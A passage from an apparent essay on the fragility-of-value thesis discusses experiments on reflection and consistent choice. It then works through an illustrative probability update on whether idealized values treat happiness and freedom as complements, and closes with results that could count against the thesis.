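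Researchers have also tested whether people accept formal rules for consistent choice once they understand them. Under one such rule, independence, if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. This rule is part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of how much a future is worth. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that many people kept violating the rule after reading an argument for it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found that many people wanted to follow such rules and revised their choices when they saw that the two conflicted. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether people want their values to be separable across goods, or whether they would redescribe the goods to make their values separable.

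All these interventions lasted minutes, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolation could involve years of learning and changes of character. The experiments suggest that brief reflection often changes judgments little and that good arguments sometimes change them more, so thorough reflection could have a wide range of effects.

### An illustrative update

Suppose that the evidence makes it 90% likely that people's present judgments treat happiness and freedom as complements, and that reflection preserves the pattern, whichever it is, with probability 0.7. Idealized values can treat the goods as complements in two ways. Either present judgments do and reflection keeps them that way, or present judgments do not and reflection reverses them:

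0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

If reflection is as likely to reverse the pattern as to keep it, the result is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 no matter how strong the evidence about present judgments is.

| Chance that reflection preserves the pattern | Present judgments 60% likely to be complementary | 90% likely | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 82% | 90% |
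| 0.7 | 54% | 66% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 34% | 30% |

If reflection has a 70% chance of preserving the pattern, perfect surveys of present judgments would raise the probability that idealized values show it only from 66% to 70%. Showing that reflection always preserves the pattern would raise that probability to 90%. For someone who starts with these numbers, research on reflection is therefore more useful than another survey of first reactions.

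Researchers could estimate the chance of preservation by asking people the same questions before and after serious reflection, but they would have to allow for inconsistent answers. In the experiment on money and years of life, people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 77% of the time. If 70% of underlying preferences survived reflection and answers stayed this noisy, only about 61% of answers would match. Without a control group that answers the questions twice but does not reflect in between, reflection would seem to change more preferences than it did.

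The calculation also assumes that reflection either keeps the pattern or flips it. Thorough reflection might instead make people start again, so that their present judgments are no evidence of what they would conclude. Suppose there is a 40% chance of that, and that someone would have put the chance of complementarity at 20% before seeing any surveys. The chance of complementarity after reflection is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If reflection always made people start again, the chance would be 20%, so 50% is not the natural default when present judgments are uninformative.

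None of these numbers is the probability that the fragility thesis is true, because complements need not be essential and substitutes can be essential. Suppose freedom has a 30% chance of being essential if the two goods are complements in idealized values and a 20% chance if they are not. If the probability of complementarity is 66%, the chance that freedom is essential is 0.66 × 0.3 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 27%. If both chances were 25%, evidence about complementarity would make no difference to this estimate. Refusals and acceptances at zero are much more direct evidence of whether a good is essential.

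### Results that could count against the thesis

The strongest evidence against the thesis would be that informed people accept a future without some good in return for much more of the others, and still accept it after hearing the best arguments on both sides. One such result would show only that the missing good isn't essential to those people. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one good whose loss would be fatal, so his critics would need the same result for each of his candidates, including variety, contact with reality and consciousness.

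People who understood the scale of the future might also refuse to trade a happy but unfree galaxy for a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction, which would count against the thesis. People's answers might depend on whether they grasp how much larger the best future could be, so researchers should ask the question at several scales.

If people who started from different cases or cultures moved closer together and towards easier trade-offs as they reflected, there would be less reason to worry about many conflicting ideals, and further reflection would be more likely to continue in the same direction. If they moved apart, the thesis might hold for some people's idealized values and fail for others'.
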